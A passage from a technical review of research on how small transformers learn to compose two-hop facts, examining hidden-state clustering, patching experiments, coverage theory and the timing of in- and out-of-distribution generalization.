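In the example, any two states have a similarity of 0.9, whether or not they represent the same entity. The gap is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, which correctly indicates that the states do not cluster by entity.

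The next table adds two cases in which the states do contain information about the entity, as a vector of length 1 shared only by that entity's states. All the parts are at right angles to one another.

| Parts of each state | Similarity to centroid | Same entity | Different entities | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vector (3), noise (1) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Common vector (3), entity vector (1), noise (1) | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
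| Entity vector (1), noise (1) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Between the first two rows, the states gain information about the entity. The gap reflects this, but the similarity to the centroid hardly changes. In the last row, the similarity to the centroid is lower, although the states contain just as much information about the entity as in the second row.

The gap is much smaller in the second row than in the third because the common vector makes up most of each state's length. Subtracting a baseline corrects for the similarity that all states share, but not for this shrinking of the gap. Gaps from different layers or networks are therefore not directly comparable as measures of how much entity information the states contain.

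Researchers had found this problem in language models years earlier. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) considers a network in which two random words have an average similarity of 0.99. In such a network, even a very high similarity between two uses of the same word would mean little. The paper corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of randomly sampled words.

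Later work explained more of the effect. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average similarity of random pairs depends strongly on the mean of the data, regardless of how the points are spread around it. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few dimensions can dominate the similarity between any two tokens' vectors. Both effects could make hidden states look more alike than their information about entities would justify.

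### Does this problem affect the fact-composition results?

Ye and colleagues' scores do not subtract a baseline, so on their own they can't rule out a vector shared by all states. But their timing is some evidence against one. A shared vector would raise ID cohesion and OOD alignment together, whereas OOD alignment rose later. A shared vector could produce this delay only if it appeared in ID-derived states before OOD-derived ones.

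Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They averaged the layer-5 states for each entity and compared these averages between entities. When they selected pairs by how many outgoing relations the two entities shared, the average similarity stayed close to zero. The least selective comparison includes almost every pair, so the baseline in their network should also be near zero. With the common vector from the worked example, the baseline would have been close to 1.

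High ID cohesion at the end of training therefore probably reflects real clustering by individual entity. However, the baseline comes from a different run, and Zhang and colleagues do not track it across the training phases, so we don't know how much of the early rise in cohesion it would explain. Ye and colleagues could check this by subtracting each state's average similarity to the centroids of other entities.

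Zhang and colleagues also found that entities were more similar when they shared more incoming relations, source entities or target entities. An average baseline would hide these differences, so a stricter test would compare Maria's states with those of entities that have similar neighbours in the graph.

### The choice of groups

The gap also depends on how researchers sort the states into groups. In their basic two-step task, Chang and colleagues grouped states by the result of the first function. The gap was largest at the position where the network had just received both inputs to that function, which corresponds to r1 in a two-hop query. It rose with the amount of training evidence that two pairs of inputs were interchangeable. For inputs with a step that never occurred in training, there was no clustering. (These inputs differ from Test-OI queries, because a network does learn OOD facts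 on their own.)

In another of their tasks, the second input directly affected both steps, as if Maria's landlord depended on whether we reached her through "boss" or "aunt". After very long training, the network reached 96% accuracy on unseen combinations. The gap was still close to zero when the researchers grouped states by the intermediate result alone, but it was large when they grouped them by both the intermediate result and the second input.

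A small gap can therefore mean either that the states do not cluster or that they cluster by something other than the bridge entity. Grouping by bridge entity makes sense for the standard fact dataset, where the answer depends only on the bridge and r2. In a dataset where the path to the bridge also affects the answer, a network could compose facts correctly and still score close to zero.

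## Does clustering cause generalization or only accompany it?

Ye and colleagues argue that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. To answer a two-hop query, the network has to form a consistent representation of the bridge entity and then use it to find the answer, and clustering provides only the first step. If they are right, every network that answers unseen queries should have clusters, but some networks with tight clusters should still answer wrongly. There is strong evidence that clusters are not enough. It is less clear whether they are necessary, because almost nobody has changed the clustering directly and measured the effect on accuracy.

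### Tight clusters with wrong answers

Test-IO queries give the clearest evidence that clustering is not enough for generalization. In the small graph, (Anna, boss, doctor) is a Test-II query and (Anna, boss, neighbour) is a Test-IO query. The state at "boss", which represents Maria, is the same in both queries, so it is equally well clustered. Yet standard networks learn to answer Test-II queries and fail on Test-IO queries.

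Zhang and colleagues trained the second step separately. After 3.5 million steps of standard training, they collected layer-5 states for entities and relations and combined them into OOD facts. For Maria's neighbour, layer 6 would receive states for Maria and "neighbour", and the target would be Frank. This extra training used no two-hop queries with OOD facts, but accuracy on Test-IO and Test-OO rose substantially within 7,750 steps. The researchers alternated it with ordinary training, so the lower layers could have changed too. Still, the most likely explanation is that the network already had a usable representation of Maria and lacked only the second step.

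Ye and colleagues base their own argument on two other experiments, which are less conclusive. ID cohesion levelled off early in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they infer that this larger network formed its clusters first and needed more training to learn the second hop, whereas the small network learned both in parallel. That is plausible, but they may have measured cohesion in a layer that the second hop does not rely on, where it could have levelled off while the states the second hop does rely on were still converging. They chose layer 5 by patching an 8-layer network, and they don't report repeating the search in Qwen, which has many more layers.

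The other experiment used three-hop queries, which have two bridge entities. The graph had 1,000 entities, 100 relations and 10,000 atomic facts, and the researchers raised the OOD share to 20% because chains of three OOD facts are rare. The graph has about a million three-hop chains. At a 5% share, about 125 of them would contain only OOD facts, compared with 8,000 at 20%. The network trained on 120,000 three-hop queries, or 15 for each ID fact. Ye and colleagues measured the first bridge at r1 after layer 5 and the second at r2 after layer 6.

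The network learned to answer unseen chains of three ID facts. Among queries with an OOD fact, it improved significantly only on those where the OOD fact came first and the other two were ID. We can't tell from the timing of the clusters whether they are sufficient for generalization, because Ye and colleagues describe that timing inconsistently.

The failures in this experiment are better evidence. When only the third fact is OOD, the states for both bridges are identical to those in an all-ID query. The network learned to answer all-ID queries but failed on those with an OOD third fact, so two well-formed bridges were not enough for a correct answer.

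### Why Test-OI is the cleaner test

The network has to learn both to represent the bridge and to use it to answer Test-II queries, so a rise in accuracy could come from progress on either. The network has largely learned the second hop of Test-OI queries by the end of Phase II. It can already find Maria's doctor when it reaches her through an ID fact. To answer (Carl, teacher, doctor), it mainly needs a state at "teacher" that the later layers treat as Maria.

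If this account is right, OOD alignment should follow Test-OI accuracy closely. It did in both of Ye and colleagues' two-hop networks. In the three-hop experiment, it also tracked accuracy on the queries that began with an OOD fact.

The training data give another reason to expect some kind of alignment. For ID facts, the network could represent Maria one way when it reaches her through Anna's boss and another way when it reaches her through Ben's aunt. Two-hop training queries begin with both facts, so the later layers could learn to handle each representation separately. No such query begins with Carl's teacher, so the later layers get no direct training on a separate representation for that fact. The state at "teacher" therefore has to resemble the ID-derived states in whatever way matters to those layers.

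That resemblance may not show up as high cosine similarity, which depends on all 768 dimensions of a state, because the later layers may use only some of them. Suppose each state for Maria is the sum of a shared vector of length 1, which the later layers use, and a vector of length 3 that depends on the fact leading to her, which they do not use. If all these vectors are at right angles, two states for Maria have a similarity of only 1/10, yet the later layers process them identically. Two states could also be very similar overall but differ in the small part that the later layers use. Researchers therefore have to swap states to find out whether they are interchangeable.

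### What patching adds

Zhang and colleagues did this in the entity-patching experiment described in the previous section. ID-derived states became interchangeable as Test-II accuracy rose, and OOD-derived states became interchangeable later, as Test-OI accuracy rose.

Patching is stronger evidence than a similarity score, but the match in timing between patching success and Test-OI accuracy can't show that clustering came first. Suppose the layer-5 state at "teacher" from (Carl, teacher) replaces the one at "aunt" in (Ben, aunt, doctor). Causal masking makes the inserted state identical to the one at "teacher" in (Carl, teacher, doctor), which is a Test-OI query. From layer 6 onwards, the network then performs nearly the same computation as it would for that query. If it answers Test-OI queries by using this state, patching success and Test-OI accuracy will rise together almost automatically.

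The experiment does show that a correct answer had to come through the inserted state, because the researchers also replaced the state at the second relation.

During memorization, the network apparently used another route. About 38% of all two-hop chains made from ID facts are training queries, so swapping ID-derived states should often have produced queries the network had memorized. Patching success was low, even though the network could answer those queries when it processed them normally.

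The random-noise control is weaker evidence that the network depends on this state, because noise can disrupt the later layers just by differing from any state they normally receive. A state for a different entity is a better control, and Ye and colleagues used one in their cross-query patching.

Chang and colleagues used a similar method, causal tracing, on two-step functions of arbitrary symbols. Translated to the example graph, it takes three runs:

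1. In the clean run, the network answers (Anna, boss, doctor) with "David".
2. In the corrupted run, it answers (Greta, coach, doctor) with "Hugo".
3. In the patched run, it processes the query about Anna again, but with one hidden state taken from the corrupted run.

They then calculated how far the inserted state moved the output towards the corrupted answer:

indirect effect = [p_patched(Hugo) − p_clean(Hugo)] / [p_corrupted(Hugo) − p_clean(Hugo)]

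If the probability of "Hugo" is 2% in the clean run, 92% in the corrupted run and 83% in the patched run, the indirect effect is 0.81/0.90 = 0.9. A value near 1 means this one state is almost enough to switch the answer.

In Chang and colleagues' two-step task, the clustered states in the lower layers, at the position corresponding to r1, clearly affected the output. This held when they varied the number of symbols from 50 to 200, and clustered states also affected the output in two more complex tasks.

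These effects show that a state's content matters, but not that the state has to belong to a tight cluster. Even if the states for Maria were widely scattered, replacing one with a state for Otto could change the answer, as long as the later layers decoded both correctly. Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that the effects don't depend on tight clustering. Clustering was stronger when the training data gave more evidence that inputs were interchangeable, but the pattern of causal effects was similar at every level of evidence. They traced only networks that had already fitted their training data, so the experiment can't show whether clustering came before generalization.

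### Has anyone changed the clustering itself?

To test directly whether generalization requires clustering, researchers would have to prevent clustering during training and see whether the network still generalizes. Nobody appears to have done this with the standard fact dataset. The closest experiments changed the training data, which may have affected clustering and generalization separately.

OOD alignment and Test-OI accuracy both stayed low when Ye and colleagues used only 50% or 30% ID facts, but the 30% run is hard to interpret. They say they kept the number of training queries per ID fact constant. At 30%, however, the average entity has six outgoing ID facts, so the graph contains only about six possible Train-II queries per ID fact. The standard ratio is 7.2, so they must have used a lower ratio or a different graph.

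In Ye and colleagues' experiment without ID atomic facts, Test-OI accuracy stayed near chance. The ID-derived states became hard to decode, while the network still had to decode entities from OOD-derived states. The two kinds of state may therefore have had incompatible forms. This fits the claim that Test-OI depends on alignment, but they report no alignment scores for this run.

Lin and colleagues tried to create alignment in a different task. They trained networks on single facts but no two-hop queries, so any correct two-hop answer required generalization. They then added an "identity bridge", a set of examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as Maria → Maria. These examples encourage the network to treat Maria as the same entity whether she is an answer or an input.

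With the identity bridge, every network tested answered some two-hop queries correctly. Three modern transformer designs reached nearly 100% accuracy in the simplest setting, which had one first-hop relation, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of relations rose to nine. When the researchers kept only some of the identity examples and hid or mislabelled the rest, accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept. This is better causal evidence than two curves that rise together, because the researchers controlled the number of identity examples.

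However, Lin and colleagues think the networks learned a shortcut from the first entity to the final answer, without first finding the bridge entity. They explain this shortcut with a simplified network that stores a row of output scores for each input token and adds the rows together. Training this network favours score tables with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values).

Suppose that, in a two-by-two table of scores, training on Anna's boss sets Anna's score for Maria to 1, and training on Maria's doctor sets Maria's score for David to 1. The other two scores are x and y.

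| Input token | Score for Maria | Score for David |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | x |
| Maria | y | 1 |

For x and y between −1 and 1, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (x − y)²). Without identity examples, y is free, and the norm reaches its minimum of 2 whenever x = y. Both can be 0, so minimizing the norm doesn't favour a link between Anna and David. The example Maria → Maria sets y to 1, and the norm is then smallest when x is also 1, where it is 2 compared with about 2.24 when x is 0. Anna's row therefore gains a score for David although no training example connects them. Maria is essential during training, but the network can answer the query without representing her.

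Anna's row and Maria's row are now identical, so this shortcut is a form of alignment. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proved a related result for a one-block transformer-based model. The model aligns its internal features and succeeds at two-hop reasoning when it has identity examples, but without them the features stay nearly at right angles and the model fails.

Xu and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. Their model can transfer a property from one entity to another if it first learns that the entities are similar and then learns the property. In the opposite order, it fits the training data but fails to transfer the property. This supports a causal role for alignment, but they train only the model's last layer in the second stage, so unlike an ordinary transformer, which keeps training all its layers, the model has no chance to align the entities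 later.

These results also concern a different kind of alignment, between the states that represent Maria as a bridge and those that represent her as an input token. In Zhang and colleagues' standard network, the two were essentially unrelated, yet the network answered all Test-II queries correctly. In-distribution generalization therefore does not require the alignment that identity examples encourage. Chang and colleagues also found that compositional tasks do not always require clustering by bridge entity, based on a task where the second input affected both steps.

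For the standard fact dataset, the evidence that clustering is necessary for generalization comes from correlations during training and patching experiments on saved networks. A more direct test would be to train a network with a penalty for similarity between layer-5 states that share a bridge entity. If Test-II accuracy still rose, clustering in that layer would not be necessary. Researchers would also have to check whether clusters formed in other layers instead, and apply a similar penalty to unrelated states to see whether the penalty itself disrupts learning.

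They could also do the opposite and pull OOD-derived states towards the matching ID centroids during Phase II. If a lack of alignment delays the rise in Test-OI accuracy, that rise should come much earlier than in an ordinary run.

### When is clustering a useful progress signal?

Clustering is useful as a progress signal only if it changes before test accuracy does. Ye and colleagues' experiments give mixed results on this.

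| Network and task | Measure | Timing | Early warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, two-hop | ID cohesion | Rises with Test-II accuracy | Little |
| Small network, two-hop | OOD alignment | Rises with Test-OI accuracy | Little |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two-hop | ID cohesion | Levels off before Test-II accuracy | Some |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, two-hop | OOD alignment | Fluctuates with Test-OI accuracy | Little |
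| Small network, three-hop | ID cohesion | Accounts conflict | Unclear |

When a clustering score rises with accuracy, testing the network on unseen queries is simpler than calculating the score. Researchers can't calculate the score without knowing which facts lead to each entity, and if they know that, they can usually construct the test queries too.

The Qwen result is more promising, but Ye and colleagues can't yet use cohesion to predict when accuracy will rise. They would first have to repeat the run and find a similar delay between cohesion and accuracy each time.

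The scores may be more useful for diagnosing a failing network. If Test-II accuracy is low but ID cohesion is high, the network probably has trouble using the bridge in the second hop. If both are low, it may not yet represent the bridge consistently. Either diagnosis would need a baseline from unrelated entities and a patching test to check whether later layers treat the states as interchangeable.

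## Which unseen queries are learned first, and why?

The Test-II curve rises smoothly, but it averages across 3,000 queries that the network learns at different times. Chang and colleagues showed that some unseen queries are learned earlier than others, and that the training data largely predict which. They followed groups of queries, so we still don't know how suddenly a single query is learned.

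Their network was the same size as the standard one but had a simpler task. Each query has three tokens from a set of 50. A random function turns the first two tokens (the opening) into an intermediate result. A second random function combines that result with the third token to give the answer. In a two-hop query about facts, the opening is (e1, r1), the intermediate result is the bridge and the third token is r2. Training included complete queries but no single steps, so the network could learn the intermediate results only by comparing answers.

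### Interchangeable openings

Anna's boss and Ben's aunt are both Maria. A network that has never seen either fact on its own could still learn that "Anna's boss" and "Ben's aunt" lead to the same answers. If Anna's boss's landlord and Ben's aunt's landlord are both Emma, then perhaps Anna's boss and Ben's aunt also have the same doctor.

Chang and colleagues call this relationship functional equivalence. Two openings are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

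1. At least k different final tokens follow both openings in the training queries.
2. Both openings give the same answer with every final token that they share.

Each shared final token is a shared context. The full definition applies to any part of a query, but openings matter most here. The k-coverage of a training set contains every query that we can turn into a training query with one or more swaps of k-equivalent parts.

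For example, we can add two facts to the small graph: Nina's cousin is also Maria, and Maria's dentist is Paul. The table shows the answers to the two-hop queries in training. Dashes mark combinations absent from training, and question marks show the two queries we want to test.

| Opening | landlord | doctor | dentist |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ben, aunt) | Emma | David | – |
| (Anna, boss) | Emma | ? | – |
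| (Nina, cousin) | – | ? | Paul |

The query (Anna, boss, doctor) is inside the 1-coverage. Its opening, (Anna, boss), and another opening, (Ben, aunt), are both followed by "landlord" in training queries that have the same answer. Replacing (Anna, boss) with (Ben, aunt) in the original query gives (Ben, aunt, doctor), a training query with the answer "David".

(Nina, cousin, doctor) is outside. Nina's cousin shares no final relation with the other openings, so two-hop queries give no evidence that it is interchangeable with any of them. Yet this is also a Test-II query, because both of its facts appear in training queries. Adding the training query (Anna, boss, dentist) → Paul would bring it inside, because we could then swap Nina's cousin for Anna's boss, and Anna's boss for Ben's aunt.

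With k = 2, both queries are outside, because no two openings in the table share two contexts.

### Why one shared context is not enough

Chang and colleagues grouped test queries by the highest k that keeps each query inside the k-coverage. (Their definition has "lowest", but their example only makes sense with "highest".) They trained on 10,000 queries for 50,000 epochs and tracked each group's accuracy. Accuracy rose much earlier for groups with a higher k, and groups with a low k still lagged after very long training.

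With 5,000 training queries, the 1-coverage already included every in-distribution test query. If one shared context were enough in practice, the network trained on 10,000 queries should have answered all of those test queries without this long delay.

A rough calculation suggests that a single match is weak evidence that two openings have the same intermediate result. Two random openings have the same result about 1 time in 50. If their results differ, they still give the same answer in a shared context about 1 time in 50, by coincidence. When two openings agree in the only context they share, a common result and a coincidence are therefore about equally likely. Two agreements are about 50 times less likely than one to occur by coincidence.

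Accuracy on the group outside coverage stayed at about 1 in 50, which is chance. This is probably weak evidence for the theory, because that group seems to be a control set in which every query includes a step that never occurs in training. The functions are random and the network saw no single steps, so no method could have done better than guess. A stronger test would use queries like the one about Nina's cousin, where training includes both steps but does not connect them.

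The link between k and timing could also have more than one cause. Openings that occur in many training queries tend to share more contexts, and the network is trained on them more often. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every opening the same number of training queries and vary only how much their final tokens overlap.

### How much training data does coverage require?

A larger set of tokens allows more possible queries, so a network needs more training examples to connect them. Chang and colleagues proved how this requirement grows for an idealized learner. For n tokens and N training queries, the learner can answer every in-distribution query with high probability if N is at least on the order of

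n^c, where c = 2.5 − 0.5/k.

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. The formula ignores logarithmic factors and applies only when n is large. A shortened version of the argument shows where the exponent comes from:

1. There are about n³ possible queries, so each one appears in training with a probability of about p = N/n³.
2. Two openings with the same intermediate result share about np² contexts on average. The probability that they share at least k is roughly (np²)^k.
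3. About n openings lead to each intermediate result. For a typical opening to have at least one k-equivalent partner, n(np²)^k must be about 1 or more.
4. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

The full proof uses results on random graphs to show that, at about this size, chains of swaps connect all the openings that share the same intermediate result.

The theorem assumes that training queries are a uniform random sample, that about n openings lead to each intermediate result, and that the learner fits all its training data and generalizes exactly as far as the k-coverage. The researchers also proved a matching lower bound for k of 2 or more, showing that with somewhat less data, this learner will probably fail on some in-distribution queries. The lower bound requires that no two intermediate results give the same answer in k or more contexts. Random functions with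 50 tokens usually violate this condition for small k, because a few of the 1,225 pairs of results should agree in five or more contexts by chance.

To compare the theorem with real networks, Chang and colleagues varied the number of tokens from 50 to 200 and, for each number, found the smallest training set that gave 99% test accuracy within 100 epochs of reaching 99% training accuracy. The size of this set grew as a power of the number of tokens, with a measured exponent of 2.26 for the standard network, 2.13 for a smaller one and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion parameters. All three exponents are within the predicted range, and the larger networks did not need less data.

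These measurements are too coarse to determine which k describes a real network. If the number of tokens quadruples, an exponent of 2 means 16 times as much data and an exponent of 2.5 means 32 times as much. Each threshold is known only to within about 25%, so small differences between exponents may not be meaningful.

Because of the 100-epoch limit, the measured threshold is also the amount of data a network needs to generalize quickly. With 50 tokens, it was near 20,000 queries, but the network trained on 10,000 still improved over tens of thousands of epochs. Two openings with the same intermediate result share about one context on average at 10,000 queries and nearly four at 20,000. Doubling the data therefore roughly quadruples the evidence for each pair, which helps explain why the change from failure to success was so sharp.

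The theorem does not apply directly to the standard fact dataset, where each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, but we can still count shared contexts. A bridge entity has about 19 outgoing ID facts, and training covers 38% of the possible two-hop queries, so two ID facts that lead to the same entity share about 2.7 contexts on average. The number ranges from zero to six or more across pairs, so we expect the network to learn some Test-II queries much earlier than others.

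### A stricter kind of unseen combination

The work on functional equivalence tests new combinations of inputs within one fixed task. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) instead tested new combinations of operations. They trained small transformers to apply a sequence of operations, such as sorting letters or keeping only the vowels, to random strings, then tested them on sequences that did not occur in training.

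Different sequences of operations can produce the same result. For example, sorting a string and then picking its most frequent letter gives the same result as picking that letter first. The researchers call this composition equivalence, and they varied how many test sequences had an equivalent in the training set. Networks trained only on final answers were right at most a few percent of the time when no test sequences had an equivalent, and roughly 80% of the time when all of them did. In a separate experiment with groups of seven equivalent sequences, the networks had to be trained on at least four or five members of a group before they could handle the rest.

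Both studies found that success on unseen combinations depends on equivalent examples in training, and that one or two are often too few. The studies may still seem to conflict, because Pruthi and colleagues conclude that these networks can't generalize to a sequence with a new overall function, while networks trained on facts eventually answer nearly all Test-II queries.

But Test-II queries are new in a weaker sense, because the network has usually seen the same two relations together in training. The standard dataset has 40,000 possible pairs of relations and 273,600 training queries, so each pair occurs about seven times on average. For (Anna, boss, doctor), the network has usually seen "boss" followed by "doctor" with someone other than Anna. A closer comparison would remove every training query that combines "boss" and "doctor". The coverage theory predicts that the network could still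 answer (Anna, boss, doctor), because it could swap Anna's boss for Ben's aunt.

Pruthi and colleagues also trained for only 100 to 200 epochs, stopping when the training loss levelled off, whereas Wang and colleagues' network needed more than 1,100 epochs to master Test-II. We therefore can't tell whether the networks that scored near zero would have improved with more training.

### The second fact has to appear as a second hop

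Swapping openings helps only if the resulting query has a known answer. If no training query goes through Maria to her doctor, treating Anna's boss and Ben's aunt as interchangeable will not produce "David".

Ye and colleagues tested this by removing every training query that used any of a chosen set of facts as the second hop, while keeping queries that used those facts as the first hop. The network failed on unseen queries that needed those facts as the second hop, but its accuracy on other queries did not change.

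They first did this with two-hop queries alone, then with the standard training data, which also include the facts on their own, and got the same result. A network could learn that Maria's doctor is David and use that fact to find David's landlord, but still fail to name the doctor of Anna's boss.

Using a fact as a first hop does not prepare the network to use it as a second hop, so the ID label is less informative than it seems. This finding also supports Wang and colleagues' explanation of why OOD second hops fail.

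Ye and colleagues also tested one saved copy of the network from early in Phase II, grouping test queries by how many training queries had the same second hop. Accuracy was higher when more training queries shared the second hop. In the standard dataset, a fact serves as a second hop about seven times on average, but around 7% of facts should do so three times or fewer by chance.

The figure caption refers to Test-OI accuracy, but the method and the main text describe Test-II queries. This is probably the same mix-up as in the 50% rule for choosing the saved copy.

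This comparison is also weaker evidence than the removal experiment. Maria's doctor will appear often as a second hop if many facts lead to Maria, but those facts also give the network more training in representing Maria. Comparing facts about the same person, such as Maria's doctor and Maria's landlord, would remove most of this difference.

### Learning without atomic facts

If networks can learn from shared answers, they should be able to compose facts they have never seen individually. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by training a network only on Train-II queries. It never saw an individual fact such as (Anna, boss) → Maria, but it still learned to answer Test-II queries.

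A comparison network also trained on the ID facts, and both runs left out the OOD facts. The network with ID facts generalized much earlier, although the paper gives no step counts in the text. Atomic facts therefore help in-distribution generalization but are not essential for it.

Their explanation starts from the hidden state at "boss", which atomic and two-hop queries share. Atomic training pushes this state, and the state at "aunt" after "Ben", towards the region from which the network can produce "Maria". Both states are already restricted to that region when the network begins to learn the second hop. Without atomic facts, they could start almost anywhere, and the network would have to bring them together using only the answers to two-hop queries.

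The restriction narrows the search, but the states for Maria are still scattered in Phase I because many different vectors can give "Maria" the highest score.

Ye and colleagues' experiment with missing ID facts fits this explanation. If atomic training includes Ben's aunt but not Anna's boss, two-hop training still encourages the network to treat the two states as interchangeable, so it can learn to produce "Maria" from both. In the experiment, the network recovered missing facts like this one as Test-II accuracy rose.

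The recovery experiment supports the idea that both kinds of query shape the same states, but it does not measure how much this speeds up learning. The earlier comparison measured speed, but adding atomic facts also gave the network more examples and more practice at producing entity names. Researchers could control for both by adding the same number of atomic examples with randomly shuffled answers. If the speedup comes from the restriction on the state at r1, the shuffled examples should not produce it and might slow learning down.

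Atomic facts also provide evidence, but coverage based on two-hop queries leaves it out. The one-hop queries "Anna's boss", "Ben's aunt" and "Carl's teacher" all have the answer Maria, even though no two-hop training query uses the fact about Carl's teacher.

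## Why does generalization across distributions come last?

The fact that Carl's teacher is Maria appears in training only on its own, never as the first hop of a query, so the training loss does not directly reward a correct answer to (Carl, teacher, doctor). Standard networks still learn to answer most queries of this type, though much later than Test-II queries.

The task partly explains this order. Answering a Test-OI query requires a working second hop, and the network learns second hops only from queries that begin with ID facts, so it could hardly master Test-OI before Test-II. But it could master both at once, so the gap between them still needs an explanation.

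### How Carl's teacher could become usable

Ye and colleagues explain the third phase as a chain of four steps. For the fact about Carl's teacher, it runs as follows:

1. The state at "boss" is the same in (Anna, boss) and (Anna, boss, doctor), because the network can't look ahead to "doctor".
2. Atomic training pushes this state towards values from which the network can output "Maria". Two-hop training teaches the later layers to find Maria's doctor from the same state. For ID facts, the state that produces Maria's name is therefore also the state that the second hop reads.
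3. Atomic training on (Carl, teacher) makes the state at "teacher" produce Maria's name too. Over time, this state moves into the cluster of ID-derived states for Maria.
4. Once it is close enough, the later layers treat it like any other state for Maria, and the network answers "David".

The first step follows from the architecture. Patching supports the fourth step, since OOD-derived states became interchangeable with ID-derived ones as Test-OI accuracy rose. The third step is the weakest because it describes the state at "teacher" moving into the cluster without explaining why it moves. Many different states can produce the name "Maria", so the atomic fact alone does not force the state into the cluster.

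The logit lens results suggest that the network may also have to move its lookup of OOD bridges to lower layers before Test-OI accuracy can rise. In layer 5, Ye and colleagues could decode the bridge directly from 67.7% of OOD-derived states in Phase I, 81.3% in Phase II and 99.8% in Phase III. ID-derived states were already much easier to decode in Phase I, perhaps because two-hop training pushes the network to identify Anna's boss by about layer 5. This training doesn't do the same for Carl's teacher, so the network may at first identify some OOD bridges only in the last few layers, too late for the second hop.

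### Less evidence for each OOD fact

When Ye and colleagues removed some ID atomic facts, the network recovered them by transferring what it had learned about (Anna, boss) from two-hop queries to the one-hop query. For Carl's teacher, it has to transfer in the opposite direction.

The first transfer came at about the same time as Test-II success, and the second came later, probably because less training supports it. A missing ID fact still serves as the first hop in about seven training queries, all of which shape its state. An OOD fact occurs in a single training example, which requires only that the state produce the right name.

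Chang and colleagues' coverage theory also predicts this order. In the standard dataset, two ID facts that lead to Maria share the one-hop answer and about 2.7 two-hop answers. The fact about Carl's teacher shares only the one-hop answer with them. But Chang and colleagues' task had no atomic facts, so applying their theory here is speculative.

One agreement is enough in principle, because in this dataset, whenever two facts lead to the same entity, every second relation gives the same answer for both. The ID facts provide thousands of examples of this, and the network could learn to extend the pattern to Carl's teacher.

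### A simple model of the transfer

In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved that training favours a similar transfer in a much simpler network. Their training data give a city and a language for some people but only a city for others. Everyone in the same city speaks the same language, so the network could infer the missing languages. The city acts as the bridge entity, and a person with only a city corresponds to an OOD fact.

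The network has one attention layer and stores what it learns in a table of scores. Suppose that Alice and Raul both live in Paris, but only Alice's language is in the training data. A simplified table would look like this:

| Person | Score for Paris | Score for French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | z |

The value of z depends on how the network stores the table. If it learns each entry directly, training favours a small Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Here the norm is √(3 + z²), which is smallest when z = 0, so the network infers nothing about Raul's language.

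If the network instead learns two matrices whose product is the table, training favours a small nuclear norm. For z up to 1, this norm is √(4 + (1 − z)²), which is smallest when z = 1. Raul's row then matches Alice's, and the network gives "French" as his language although no training example rewarded that answer.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions on 80 people in 20 groups of four, giving the second fact for only one person in each group. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices answered the test questions correctly.

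Transformers multiply many matrices together, so a similar tendency could pull Carl's teacher towards the other facts about Maria. But the theorem describes only where training eventually leads, so it can't explain why Test-OI takes so long. It also treats each person as a single token, whereas the network trained on facts has to combine "Carl" and "teacher" before it has anything to align.

### Runs with fewer ID facts

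Ye and colleagues suggest that frequent exposure to atomic facts drives the alignment. They tested this with runs at 80%, 50% and 30% ID facts, and only the 80% run reached Phase III.

Lowering the share of ID facts also increased the number of OOD facts and reduced the number of two-hop training queries, because the total number of atomic facts and the inferred-to-atomic ratio were fixed. The next table shows the expected numbers, assuming the standard ratio of 7.2.

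| ID/OOD split | Training queries | Share of possible ID–ID queries | ID and OOD facts per bridge entity | Third phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 (standard) | 273,600 | 38% | 19 and 1 | Yes |
| 80/20 | 230,400 | 45% | 16 and 4 | Yes |
| 50/50 | 144,000 | 72% | 10 and 10 | No |
| 30/70 | 72,000 at most | Up to 100% | 6 and 14 | No |

(At 30%, the graph has too few ID–ID chains for a ratio of 7.2.)

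The 50/50 run has over a third fewer training queries than the 80/20 run, and it has 20,000 OOD facts instead of 8,000. Either change could have prevented the third phase.

The makeup of the training data is evidence against frequent exposure as the main cause. Every atomic fact is in the training data at every split, and atomic facts make up about 15% of the training examples at 80/20 and 22% at 50/50. With random sampling, each OOD fact would therefore come up more often per step in the 50/50 run, which failed.

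Weaker evidence about the ID facts is also an unlikely cause. At 50/50, each ID fact still serves as a second hop about seven times, and two ID facts that lead to the same entity would share about 5.2 two-hop answers, compared with 3.2 at 80/20. Ye and colleagues also suggest that ID facts must greatly outnumber OOD facts for the OOD-derived states to join their clusters, which fits the results better.

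Huang and colleagues' theory doesn't predict a cut-off between these splits. For a person whose second fact is missing, they prove that the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least

min(√(m_train/m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people in the group with both facts and m_test is the number with only one. If we substitute the numbers of ID and OOD facts per bridge entity, the bound is 1 at both 80/20 and 50/50, and about 0.65 at 30/70. The transfer should eventually succeed at every split.

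The failed runs may have been too short. Even at the standard split, Zhang and colleagues needed 11 days on four processors to reach a little over 80% on Test-OI, so a network that learned several times more slowly could be mistaken for one that never learns.

A cleaner experiment would keep the 20,000 ID facts and 144,000 training queries of the 50/50 run but include only 1,000 OOD facts. If the third phase returned, the large number of OOD facts must have prevented it in the 50/50 run. If it didn't, that run probably had too few ID facts or training queries.

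### Removing the ID atomic facts

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues tested the second step of their explanation, which depends on training on the ID atomic facts. When they removed all these facts and kept the rest of the training data, Test-OI accuracy stayed near chance.

Their explanation predicts this. When the network doesn't need to produce Maria's name at "boss", it can represent her there in a code that doesn't match the state at "teacher".

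Other explanations predict the same failure, though. In this training set, no first fact appears both alone and in a two-hop query, so even a network that could learn a general rule relating one-hop and two-hop answers would have had no examples to learn it from. Atomic facts also fell from about 13% of the training examples to less than 1%.

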